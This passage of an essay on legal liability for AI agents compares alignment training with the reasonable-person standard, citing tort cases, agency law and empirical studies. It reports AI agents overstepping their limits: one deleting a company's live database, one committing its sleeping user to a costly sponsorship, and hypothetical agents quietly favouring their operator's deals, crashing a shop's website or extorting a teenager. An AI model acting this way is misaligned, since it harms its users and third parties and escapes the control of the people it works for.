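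*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that developers shouldn't escape liability just because the particular path to a harm was novel or obscure. *Carroll Towing* supports this. The barge's owner couldn't have predicted the tanker's propeller, but it could predict that barges in a crowded harbor sometimes break loose. A developer can similarly predict that some agents will delete the wrong data, even though nobody at Anthropic or Cursor could have predicted the exact steps by which an agent would delete PocketOS's database.

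This answer shows that the developer has a duty to take precautions, but not how much of a particular loss the developer caused. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks courts can handle this uncertainty because they already decide medical malpractice cases in which nobody knows whether better treatment would have saved the patient. Herbosch concludes that liability law needs specific refinements for AI agents rather than a new system.

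Several companies may have contributed to one accident. At PocketOS, a more cautious model, a stricter programming tool, an undo period at Railway or a token with narrower permissions might each have prevented the loss. PocketOS could also have kept backups elsewhere. The Hand formula applies to each of these precautions, so more than one party can be negligent. In *Carroll Towing*, three companies, including the barge's owner, each bore a third of the loss from the sinking. Gabison and Xian explain that when a court can't separate the causes, it may let the victim recover the full amount from any defendant, and the defendants then have to settle the shares among themselves.

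### Judging the system itself

A court could also compare what the software did with what a reasonable person would have done. Ayres and Balkin start from the premise that many legal rules depend on intention, and that AI systems don't have intentions as people do. If nothing replaced intention in these rules, people might escape liability by using AI.

They propose two replacements that the law already uses for people and companies. One is to presume that a system intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The other is to ignore intention and judge conduct against an outside standard, such as reasonable care. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) similarly set out factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. They argue that this achieves the practical effects of legal personhood without making AI systems legal persons.

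One objection to outside standards is that they can be harsh. American courts sometimes require proof of what a person was thinking because people who fear lawsuits over honest mistakes may stop speaking freely. Ayres and Balkin reply that this requirement protects human liberty, which current AI systems don't have. That answers the objection for the systems, but the companies behind them can still become overcautious. A developer that feared being sued over every false statement might make its model refuse to discuss living people.

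A court can judge the system's conduct without making the system pay. The decree in *The T. J. Hooper* held the tugs and barges themselves liable. Admiralty law lets claimants sue a ship, which a court can then have sold to pay them. An AI agent has no assets, and Ayres and Balkin insist that the responsible parties are always the people and organizations that use or build it.

Their proposal contains two tests that can give different results. Suppose an agent deletes a live database once in 100,000 tasks, through a mistake no careful engineer would make, even though its developer took every precaution worth its cost. The agent fell short if the court compares it with a careful engineer, and the business using it pays for the loss, but if the court asks whether the designers were careful, nobody was negligent and the victim bears the loss.

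Ayres and Balkin use both. They hold an AI system that performs a fiduciary's work to the human fiduciary's standard. But they refuse to compare a language model that defames someone with a careless journalist, since models don't investigate sources, and look instead at how people designed it. (They describe the fiduciary standard as the highest level of care, which suits the duty of loyalty better than §8.08, with its comparison to what similar agents normally do. Sitkoff (2024) treats loyalty and care as separate duties found in every fiduciary relationship.)

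Comparing an agent with a human seems better when the agent takes over a job that people already do, because courts know what careful work looks like there. The comparison is also fair to safe systems, since a business whose agent makes one careless mistake a year would pay for one, while a competitor whose staff make three would pay for three. It is less useful for work that no person does, such as checking millions of transactions a second.

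### The Reasonable Agent Standard

Yao proposes judging the agent's design. An agent would meet the "Reasonable Agent Standard" if its interface and architecture enforced certain conditions of genuine cooperation, which Yao takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on shared plans. For example, two people painting a house together each rely on the other's part of the plan and adjust to what the other does. Yao doesn't think current AI systems cooperate in this full sense, but they behave enough like partners for users to trust them and stop checking.

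One of Yao's cases is a March 2026 New York Times report about Sebastian Heyneman, who had asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman couldn't pay, and the organizers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

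The standard has four design commitments:

- *Constraint verification gates.* The agent describes any high-risk action and gets the user's confirmation before taking it. High-risk actions include those that are irreversible, affect third parties, involve significant money or have legal consequences. Heyneman's agent would have had to wake him or wait.
- *Epistemic transparency.* When someone might rely on the agent's advice for an important decision, the interface shows its sources and how uncertain it is. Yao's example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which lawyers filed a brief containing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented.
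- *Runtime grounding.* During long tasks, the agent checks from time to time that it is still pursuing what the user asked for. It might renew its permissions or stop after a certain number of tool calls.
- *Forensic logging.* Whoever controls the records keeps a history of instructions, approvals and actions that nobody can secretly alter. If records are missing, a court may count that against the party that should have kept them.

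Yao favors judging an AI system's design because courts can assess it more easily than the system's output. To decide whether an output was reasonable, a court would need expertise in machine learning that most judges and juries lack. They can more easily establish whether an agent had a confirmation step by examining its code, interface and logs.

The logs would also help to divide responsibility. If they show that the agent took the harmful step to pursue the user's goal, as with the Davos sponsorship, the step was an unauthorized means to that goal. The developer or deployer may then be liable for allowing the agent to make large commitments without a spending cap or confirmation. A user who knowingly gave the agent full discretion over spending may have to bear part of the loss. If the agent replaced the user's goal with another, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable and would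 not hold the user liable.

The main problem is that a design feature can be present without working. Most of Anthropic's testers saw a permission prompt and approved the dangerous command anyway. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to confirmation steps and that the standard needs testing. Until then, a developer might satisfy a court with a prompt that protects almost nobody. The hosting company's figures show the opposite risk. Yao's standard would still require confirmation for a deletion that affects third parties, even if the company's undo period made the burden of confirming greater than the benefit.

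Judges would also still have to decide some technical questions, such as whether an action was high-risk and whether the checks came often enough, and those are matters of degree. The four commitments would be more useful as a list of precautions to weigh under the Hand formula than as a complete definition of reasonable care.

### Liability without carelessness

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm that a defective product causes, even if it took reasonable care. American law recognizes defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. Strict liability is often less strict than it sounds because, as Ayres and Balkin point out, courts assess designs with a risk-utility test, which weighs a product's dangers against its benefits and the cost of making it safer. For the hosting company, the test would probably lead to the same result as the Hand formula.

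Liability for manufacturing defects is stricter, because a product that departs from its intended design is defective even if the manufacturer was careful. Herbosch proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. The developer would then be liable without proof that it should have chosen its data differently, although a court would still have to decide what counts as inadequate.

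If a fully strict rule made the hosting company pay for every wrong deletion, the company would still choose the undo period, which has the lowest total in the table, $40,000. It would make the same choice under a negligence rule, but its customers would bear the remaining $10,000 in losses. A strict rule would also affect whether the company offered the service at all. If the service made a profit of $6,000 a year after paying for the undo period, it would do more harm than good, because the profit would be less than the $10,000 in losses. A strict rule would make the service unprofitable, but a negligence rule would let the company keep running it.

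One argument against strict liability is that users who expect compensation have less reason to name the right volume. Courts can reduce this problem by cutting the damages of careless claimants, as the court did with the barge owner in *Carroll Towing*. Another difficulty is that services usually fall under negligence rather than product liability. Gabison and Xian note that software has features of both products and services, and that agents resemble services more as they become more autonomous. Strict liability therefore applies less clearly to agents that do more for their users.

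### What legislatures have decided

Yao reports that California's AB 316, which the governor approved in October 2025, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomous operation as a standalone defense. The law has been in force since January 2026 and would block an argument like Air Canada's, that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions. But a defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care or that someone else caused the harm, so AB 316 doesn't settle how much care is enough or how to divide a loss between a user and a developer.

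The European Union has moved toward strict liability. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A court can presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely and the case is so technically complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault but abandoned it in early 2025, according to Kierans and colleagues.

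The Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction of data that people don't use for professional purposes. Someone whose agent deleted their family photographs could claim the cost of recovering them. PocketOS couldn't have used it, because only individuals can claim and the database was for business. It wouldn't have helped Fowler with his eggs either, since he had lost only money.

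## Is value alignment the same thing as reasonableness?

Liability law mostly deals with losses after they have happened. Developers try to prevent losses by training agents to behave well when their instructions don't cover a situation. If this training worked perfectly, an aligned AI agent might turn out to be exactly what courts call a reasonable agent. The argument for equating the two runs as follows:

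1. Instructions to any agent are incomplete.
2. When the agent is a person, courts fill the gaps with what a reasonable agent would have understood and done.
3. Alignment training teaches an AI system to supply what its instructions leave out.
4. So alignment does for AI agents what reasonableness does for human agents.

Almost everyone agrees that instructions are incomplete. It is less clear that training provides the same things courts do, or that a standard of reasonableness serves only to fill gaps.

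The argument's clearest legal support is Riedl and Desai's comparison of implied authority with alignment. They don't equate the two, but both determine what an agent may do where nobody has stated it explicitly.

### The boxes and the vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield support the parallel with an example from earlier research on AI accidents. A robot learns to carry boxes across a room with no obstacles. When people put it to work, a vase of water stands in its path. Its reward depends only on the boxes it carries, so it knocks the vase over.

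They then imagine hiring a person on the same terms. The contract pays a fixed amount per box and doesn't mention vases, and there are none in the room when she is hired. When one appears, she walks around it. She knows that if she breaks it, the owner may deduct the cost from her pay or fire her, other employers may hear about it, and she will probably feel guilty. The written terms are therefore only part of her contract, and social norms supply the rest. Those norms also limit what she owes, so nobody would expect her to finish the job if the owner locked her out.

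A longer list of rules would not give the robot the same ability, because the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need and nobody cares about the vase, the mover should take the direct route. If the patients believe that breaking the vase would anger the gods and slow their recovery, perhaps she shouldn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to predict how a community would judge an action, and to treat predicted condemnation as a reason not to take it.

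Suppose the robot earns one point per box and can move 40 boxes in an hour by the direct route or 36 by going around the vase. With no penalty, it takes the direct route. A fixed penalty of 10 points for breaking the vase lowers that route's score to 30, so the robot goes around, even when the patients are waiting. The designer could instead multiply the 10 points by the chance that people would condemn the breakage. At 90 percent, the direct route scores 31 and the robot goes around. At 5 percent, the direct route scores 39.5 and the robot takes it.

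This example supports the third step of the argument. The robot failed because it lacked knowledge that the mover had, and training could supply that knowledge. Language models already have much of it from the text they were trained on.

But the mover avoids the vase without a court's help. She learned as a child how people react to broken property. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research showing that between the ages of two and three, children begin to understand that rules depend on context. Alignment training resembles this upbringing more than it resembles a legal standard. The standard matters if the vase breaks and someone has to decide whether she was careful enough.

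### A standard and a disposition

A person can do his honest best and still fall short of the legal standard. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) describes the English case of *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which a man built a haystack at the edge of his land. When his neighbor repeatedly warned him that it could catch fire, he said he would chance it, and built a chimney through the stack. The stack burned, and the fire spread to the neighbor's property. The man argued that he wasn't intelligent enough to have foreseen this, but the court held him to what a reasonable person would have known.

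An AI agent could fail in the same way. Its developer might have trained it, as well as anyone knows how, to protect other people's property, but it might not know that a damp haystack can heat up and ignite. Many researchers would call this a failure of capability rather than alignment. If they are right, alignment is not the same as reasonableness, which requires good aims and enough competence to act on them.

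Courts also give reasons. If the mover says she couldn't see the vase because the owner had switched off the lights, the court has to decide whether that excuses her, and its answer guides the next mover. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) argues that giving reasons makes decisions more legitimate and partly makes up for the fact that the public can't watch every decision as it happens. Training adjusts a model's weights without any exchange of reasons, and a model's own account of why it did something is often unreliable.

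The difference in timing is smaller than it first appears. Rane points out that few disputes reach a court, because people mostly know what counts as reasonable and act on it, so the standard also influences behavior before any dispute. It can do this partly because it exists separately from anyone's habits, which is also why a careless driver can find out that his driving is unreasonable. An AI agent's training, however, cannot be the test of whether that training was good enough.

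Human agents also face penalties, which don't deter software. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see a natural counterpart to guilt in a system that assigns a negative value to actions it expects people to condemn. This could replace the penalty as a motive, but it would not replace the money that the mover pays for the vase. Even if the robot is well trained, a broken vase leaves its owner with a loss, and a court still has to decide which person or company should bear it.

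### Whose judgment the training copies

Training on human preferences teaches a model what its annotators tend to favor. Rane stresses that the reasonable person is not the average person, who occasionally texts while driving. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which the legal scholar Kevin Tobia asked more than 200 ordinary people about 13 quantities, such as how many weeks late a building project runs. The amounts they considered reasonable fell between those they thought average and those they thought ideal. If people believed that projects usually ran six weeks late and ideally finished on time, they might call a three-week delay reasonable.

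This is a weaker objection to the parallel than it might seem, because annotators judge responses, and people often judge better than they behave. Someone who texts while driving may still prefer an answer that advises against it. A model trained on such judgments could therefore be more careful than the people who made them.

Jurors, like annotators, are ordinary people, so relying on lay judgment isn't unique to AI training. But jurors hear evidence from both sides about one set of events, receive instructions on the law, and must decide together. An annotator typically works alone, comparing two pieces of text with a good deal of discretion over what makes one better. Averaging thousands of these choices removes some individual quirks, but it doesn't supply the facts or arguments a jury would have heard.

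### The cheaper offer

AI developers have often summarized the aims of alignment as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Riedl and Desai argue that these leave out loyalty to the principal and disclosure to the people the agent deals with, both of which agency law requires of human agents.

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys it for $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user pays an extra $25, though the agent appears helpful and the purchase harmless because the price is within the limit. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty, which requires agents to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the task.

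A defender of the usual three aims could reply that a truly helpful agent would have bought the cheaper item, and a truly honest one would have mentioned it. That is a fair objection to reading "helpful" and "honest" narrowly. But the duty of loyalty is more precise than "be helpful", because it specifies whose benefit counts when the user and the company want different things.

Riedl and Desai also consider a version in which nobody has paid for influence. The user wants a phonograph, and two sellers offer identical ones. The agent picks the more expensive seller because that seller has committed to ending animal cruelty, a cause that fits the values the agent was trained on. The alignment training itself makes the agent disloyal. Some users would gladly pay more to support the cause, but the agent hasn't asked whether this user would. It could avoid the problem by showing the user both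 offers and explaining the difference.

The same behavior can be loyal or disloyal depending on whom the agent represents. In its February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI approved of an assistant that declines to discuss a competitor's product and offers to describe its own company's. That is appropriate for a shop's assistant, which works for the seller. An agent that a platform offers to shoppers would be working against them if it did the same. The model might receive nearly identical instructions in both cases, so its developer can't make it loyal just by training it to follow the system prompt.

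Disclosing whom an agent acts for protects third parties. Riedl and Desai give the example of bots that book restaurant tables and resell the reservations. If a reservation goes unsold, the restaurant has an empty table and nobody to charge. The restaurant might welcome an agent acting for a real customer, but it needs to know which kind of agent it is dealing with. Disclosure is more important when the agent is an AI system, because the restaurant can't collect from a program as it could from a human agent who hid the principal.

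Riedl and Desai propose adding loyalty and disclosure to what alignment training teaches. That would improve the training and bring it closer to agency law. It would also show that training doesn't supply these duties automatically, since someone had to notice they were missing and decide to add them.

### Good aims and careful conduct

Loyalty is also separate from care toward strangers. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a phonograph for less than $500, and the agent must check whether a small dealer has one in stock. Whether the agent serves the user or the company that runs it, it may check the dealer's website carefully or carelessly.

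| | Careful with the dealer's website | Careless with the dealer's website |
|---|---|---|
| Serves the user | Checks the stock once and buys at $425 | Sends so many requests that the site crashes, then buys at $425 |
| Serves the company | Checks the stock once and buys at $450 because of a deal with the seller | Crashes the site, then buys at $450 because of the deal |

The agent that crashes the website and pays $425 gives its user what they wanted. If its training rewards satisfied users, this purchase will score well, because the user sees a cheap phonograph and doesn't know the website crashed. The agent that checks once and pays $450 takes reasonable care not to harm strangers, but its purchase shortchanges its own user.

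Someone could object that an agent that crashes a shop's website isn't aligned with human values, since most people value other people's livelihoods. On this broad definition, no aligned agent could be careless toward the dealer. But the argument's third step would then have to make the much stronger claim that training teaches the agent to protect everyone its actions affect, as well as to work out what its user left unsaid. The parallel looks most convincing when "alignment" changes meaning, from inferring a user's wishes in the third step, which current training does fairly well, to concern for everyone in the conclusion.

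The broad definition also makes it harder to tell whether a system is aligned. A user can say whether the agent bought the right phonograph, but nobody can consult everyone the purchase might affect, and those people may disagree about how many requests to a website are too many. Courts settle disagreements like this with the reasonableness standard, so the broad definition reintroduces that standard without specifying how a model should apply it.

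### Training toward the law

A natural response is to make reasonableness, or law more generally, an explicit aim of training. Rane argues that AI researchers should adopt the reasonable person standard as a target. Tests of AI models usually count mistakes, but Rane thinks the kind of mistake matters too, including whether a person could understand it, work around it and limit the damage. An agent that orders the wrong size of eggs once in a hundred purchases has the same error rate as one that empties a bank account just as often, but people are used to handling only the first kind of mistake.

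Rane also draws on contract law, where courts look at how a reasonable person would have understood someone's words. In *Embry v. Hargadine, McKittrick Dry Goods Co.* (1907), an employee told the company's president that he would quit unless he got a contract for the next year. The president told him he was all right and should go ahead and not worry. The company later fired him, and the president said he had never meant to renew the contract. The court held that the president's words were enough for a reasonable person to think he had meant to renew it. If a company's AI agent wrote the same thing to an employee, a court could ask how a reasonable employee would have read it, without deciding what the model intended.

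Reasonableness is harder to turn into a training target than into a test. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), a Nevada judge told a jury that proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" was about seven and a half on a scale of ten. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction because the concept is "inherently qualitative". Common training methods need a score for every response, but a developer can use scores to rank responses without believing that reasonableness is a number. Someone still has to decide the ranking, and people in different places would rank responses differently. Rane describes software that searches drone footage of African national parks for poachers. Developers in the United States might not think of local farmers, who often have to shoot predators that attack their livestock along the parks' borders.

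Kolt and colleagues propose a wider program called legal alignment, which would use law in three ways to design AI systems. Developers could train systems to comply with the content of laws, so that an agent writing an advertisement would avoid fraud even if fraud law doesn't apply to software. They could use methods of legal interpretation to read vague principles. They could also copy legal structures, such as the duty of loyalty.

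The main attraction of designing a system to follow current law is that democratic legislatures make law through a process that people can watch, contest and vote to change, whereas companies write their own guidance for models, usually with little public involvement. The system's target would also change with the law, provided that its developers keep its information up to date. This approach answers part of the objection that alignment lacks public reasons, because the developer could point to a statute or a court's decision. The model might still have acted for some other reason, though.

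Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound" and expect it to work alongside other methods. No law specifies which eggs a shopper likes, so complying with the law leaves many gaps in an objective. Someone also has to choose which law applies when the user, the developer, the servers and the people affected are in different countries. Kolt and colleagues regard legal alignment and liability for the companies that build and use AI as mutually supportive, and do not want alignment to replace liability. This fits the distinction between a disposition and a standard.

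*Law-Following AI* (2025) focuses on conflicts between the law and the agent's own principal. It uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that serve their principals loyally and break the law whenever doing so is worth the risk. A henchman might obey many laws, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid attention. In one scenario, set in 2028, an agent working for criminals threatens a 16-year-old with fake pornography and extorts $90,000 in cryptocurrency from him. The agent does exactly what its principals want, so it would count as aligned if alignment depended only on them.

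Under agency law, human agents only have to follow lawful instructions, and they can't escape liability by blaming the person who gave an unlawful one. *Law-Following AI* proposes that the law impose duties directly on highly capable AI agents and require developers to design agents that comply, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. This wouldn't require giving the agents rights or treating them as legal persons. The paper argues that if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would make sense to require it to do so.

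Despite the proposal's name, agents wouldn't have to obey every law perfectly and could sometimes take actions that might prove illegal. The paper leaves open which laws should count, but gives priority to central parts of constitutional and criminal law and to basic tort law. It also predicts that some customers would prefer henchmen, since every legal limit restricts what an agent can do for them. Developers may therefore be reluctant to add these limits unless the law requires their competitors to add them too.

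An agent built this way would refuse to extort money from teenagers. It might also be gentler with the dealer's website, because basic tort law includes the duty to take reasonable care. But to follow that part of the law, the agent would have to work out how much care is reasonable in a situation no court has considered. Legal training can direct a model to the standard of reasonableness, but the model still needs good judgment to apply it. *Law-Following AI* itself falls back on the standard for crimes that require intent, and suggests asking whether a reasonable person with the agent's information and cognitive abilities would have expected the harm.

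### Do models know what people find reasonable?

For training to produce reasonable conduct, models need at least a fair idea of what people consider reasonable. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, tested whether they have one by repeating three published experiments with language models in place of human participants. Each session had no memory of the others, so a model couldn't adjust one answer to match another. In the main version, the models played invented people with specified ages, incomes, politics and personalities.

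In the first experiment, the legal scholar Christopher Jaeger asked people to judge whether someone who had caused an accident was negligent. He told participants whether 90 or 10 percent of people took a precaution, and whether it was cheap or expensive compared with the harm it would prevent. On a 21-point scale, they judged skipping a common precaution 4.98 points more negligent than skipping a rare one. They judged skipping a cheap precaution only 1.1 points more negligent than skipping an expensive one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

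Seven models showed the same overall pattern, with custom moving their judgments by 9.71 points and cost by 4.41. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro gave cost more weight than custom. The models therefore learned an ordinary way of thinking that differs from what law textbooks teach, but they reacted about twice as strongly as people did to custom and about four times as strongly to cost.

It isn't clear that an AI agent should match lay judgments of reasonableness. In *The T. J. Hooper*, Hand warned that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution. A model that copied lay judgments could excuse a company for leaving out an undo period just because its competitors did. The models weigh cost more heavily than people do, which brings them a little closer to the Hand formula but makes them worse at predicting people's judgments.

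The second experiment, by Roseanna Sommers, concerned a customer who buys something only to earn reward points and plans to give it away. The clerk lies either about what the product is or about whether it earns points. People said the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet they rated his consent higher in that case, at 4.72 out of 7, compared with 3.68 when the clerk lied about the product. The models ranked the cases in the same order but gave much lower ratings, 2.42 and 2.08. A company might do well using the models to compare two cases, but it could go badly wrong using them to decide whether customers would feel they had consented.

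The third experiment involved a seller who promised no fees but charged a $2.99 fee disclosed only in the fine print. Lay people thought that a court would probably enforce the fee, were less sure that the customer had consented to it, and thought it unfair. All eight models ranked the three questions in this order. Five of the eight gave answers closer to those of lay people than to those of legally trained people, but with so few models, this split could be due to chance.

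Arbel recognizes that the models' training data may include the studies. Separate sessions and random assignment prevent a model from comparing its answers, but they don't stop it from repeating a pattern described in that data. New experiments run on people after a model's training has ended would give stronger evidence.

Patel and colleagues asked for numbers instead of comparisons. They asked 500 people 25 questions about quantities, with about half the participants giving the legally reasonable quantity and the rest giving the ideal one. They also asked 26 models from 2024 and 2025 each reasonableness question 20 times, telling them to answer without explaining their reasoning. The medians below come from questions on which the models leaned toward governments or companies.

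| Reasonable quantity | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Time an employer can bar a former employee from joining a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

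Patel and colleagues conclude that the models track human judgments fairly well and that no typical answer is "wildly divergent". That is hard to accept for immigrant detention, where the models' median is nine times the human median. The gap was much smaller on most other questions, and the researchers found no significant difference for construction delays and inappropriate comments at work.

The models' answers also matched one another far more than people's did. Asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home, nearly all the models answered 24 hours. Patel and colleagues interpret this as treating a flexible standard like a fixed rule. The answers may reflect actual rules, since some US states require 24 hours' notice and federal immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing someone after a final order. If so, the models' apparent sympathy for governments might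 partly be knowledge of the law. The answers would then be a less useful guide to public opinion, but not necessarily worse legal answers.

Across all the questions, the models' answers were slightly more like those of men, white people, older people and people with degrees. For example, on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged 0.702 with white participants and 0.686 with everyone else. The researchers report these gaps as statistically significant, but they tested them on thousands of simulated samples drawn from the same few hundred people, which can make even a trivial gap look significant.

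Neither study compared the models with judges' decisions, so they don't show whether a model could predict what a court would find reasonable. The survey questions also left out most of what a court would consider. For example, how long a traffic stop should last depends on why the police stopped the car, so no single number is a good answer for every stop.

A model that predicts people's judgments well may still act unreasonably. In these experiments, the question made it clear that reasonableness was the issue. An agent partway through a long task has to notice for itself that reasonableness is at issue, often when a shortcut would let it finish. As soon as Crane asked, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database could list the rules it had broken, but it had not applied them before it sent the command.
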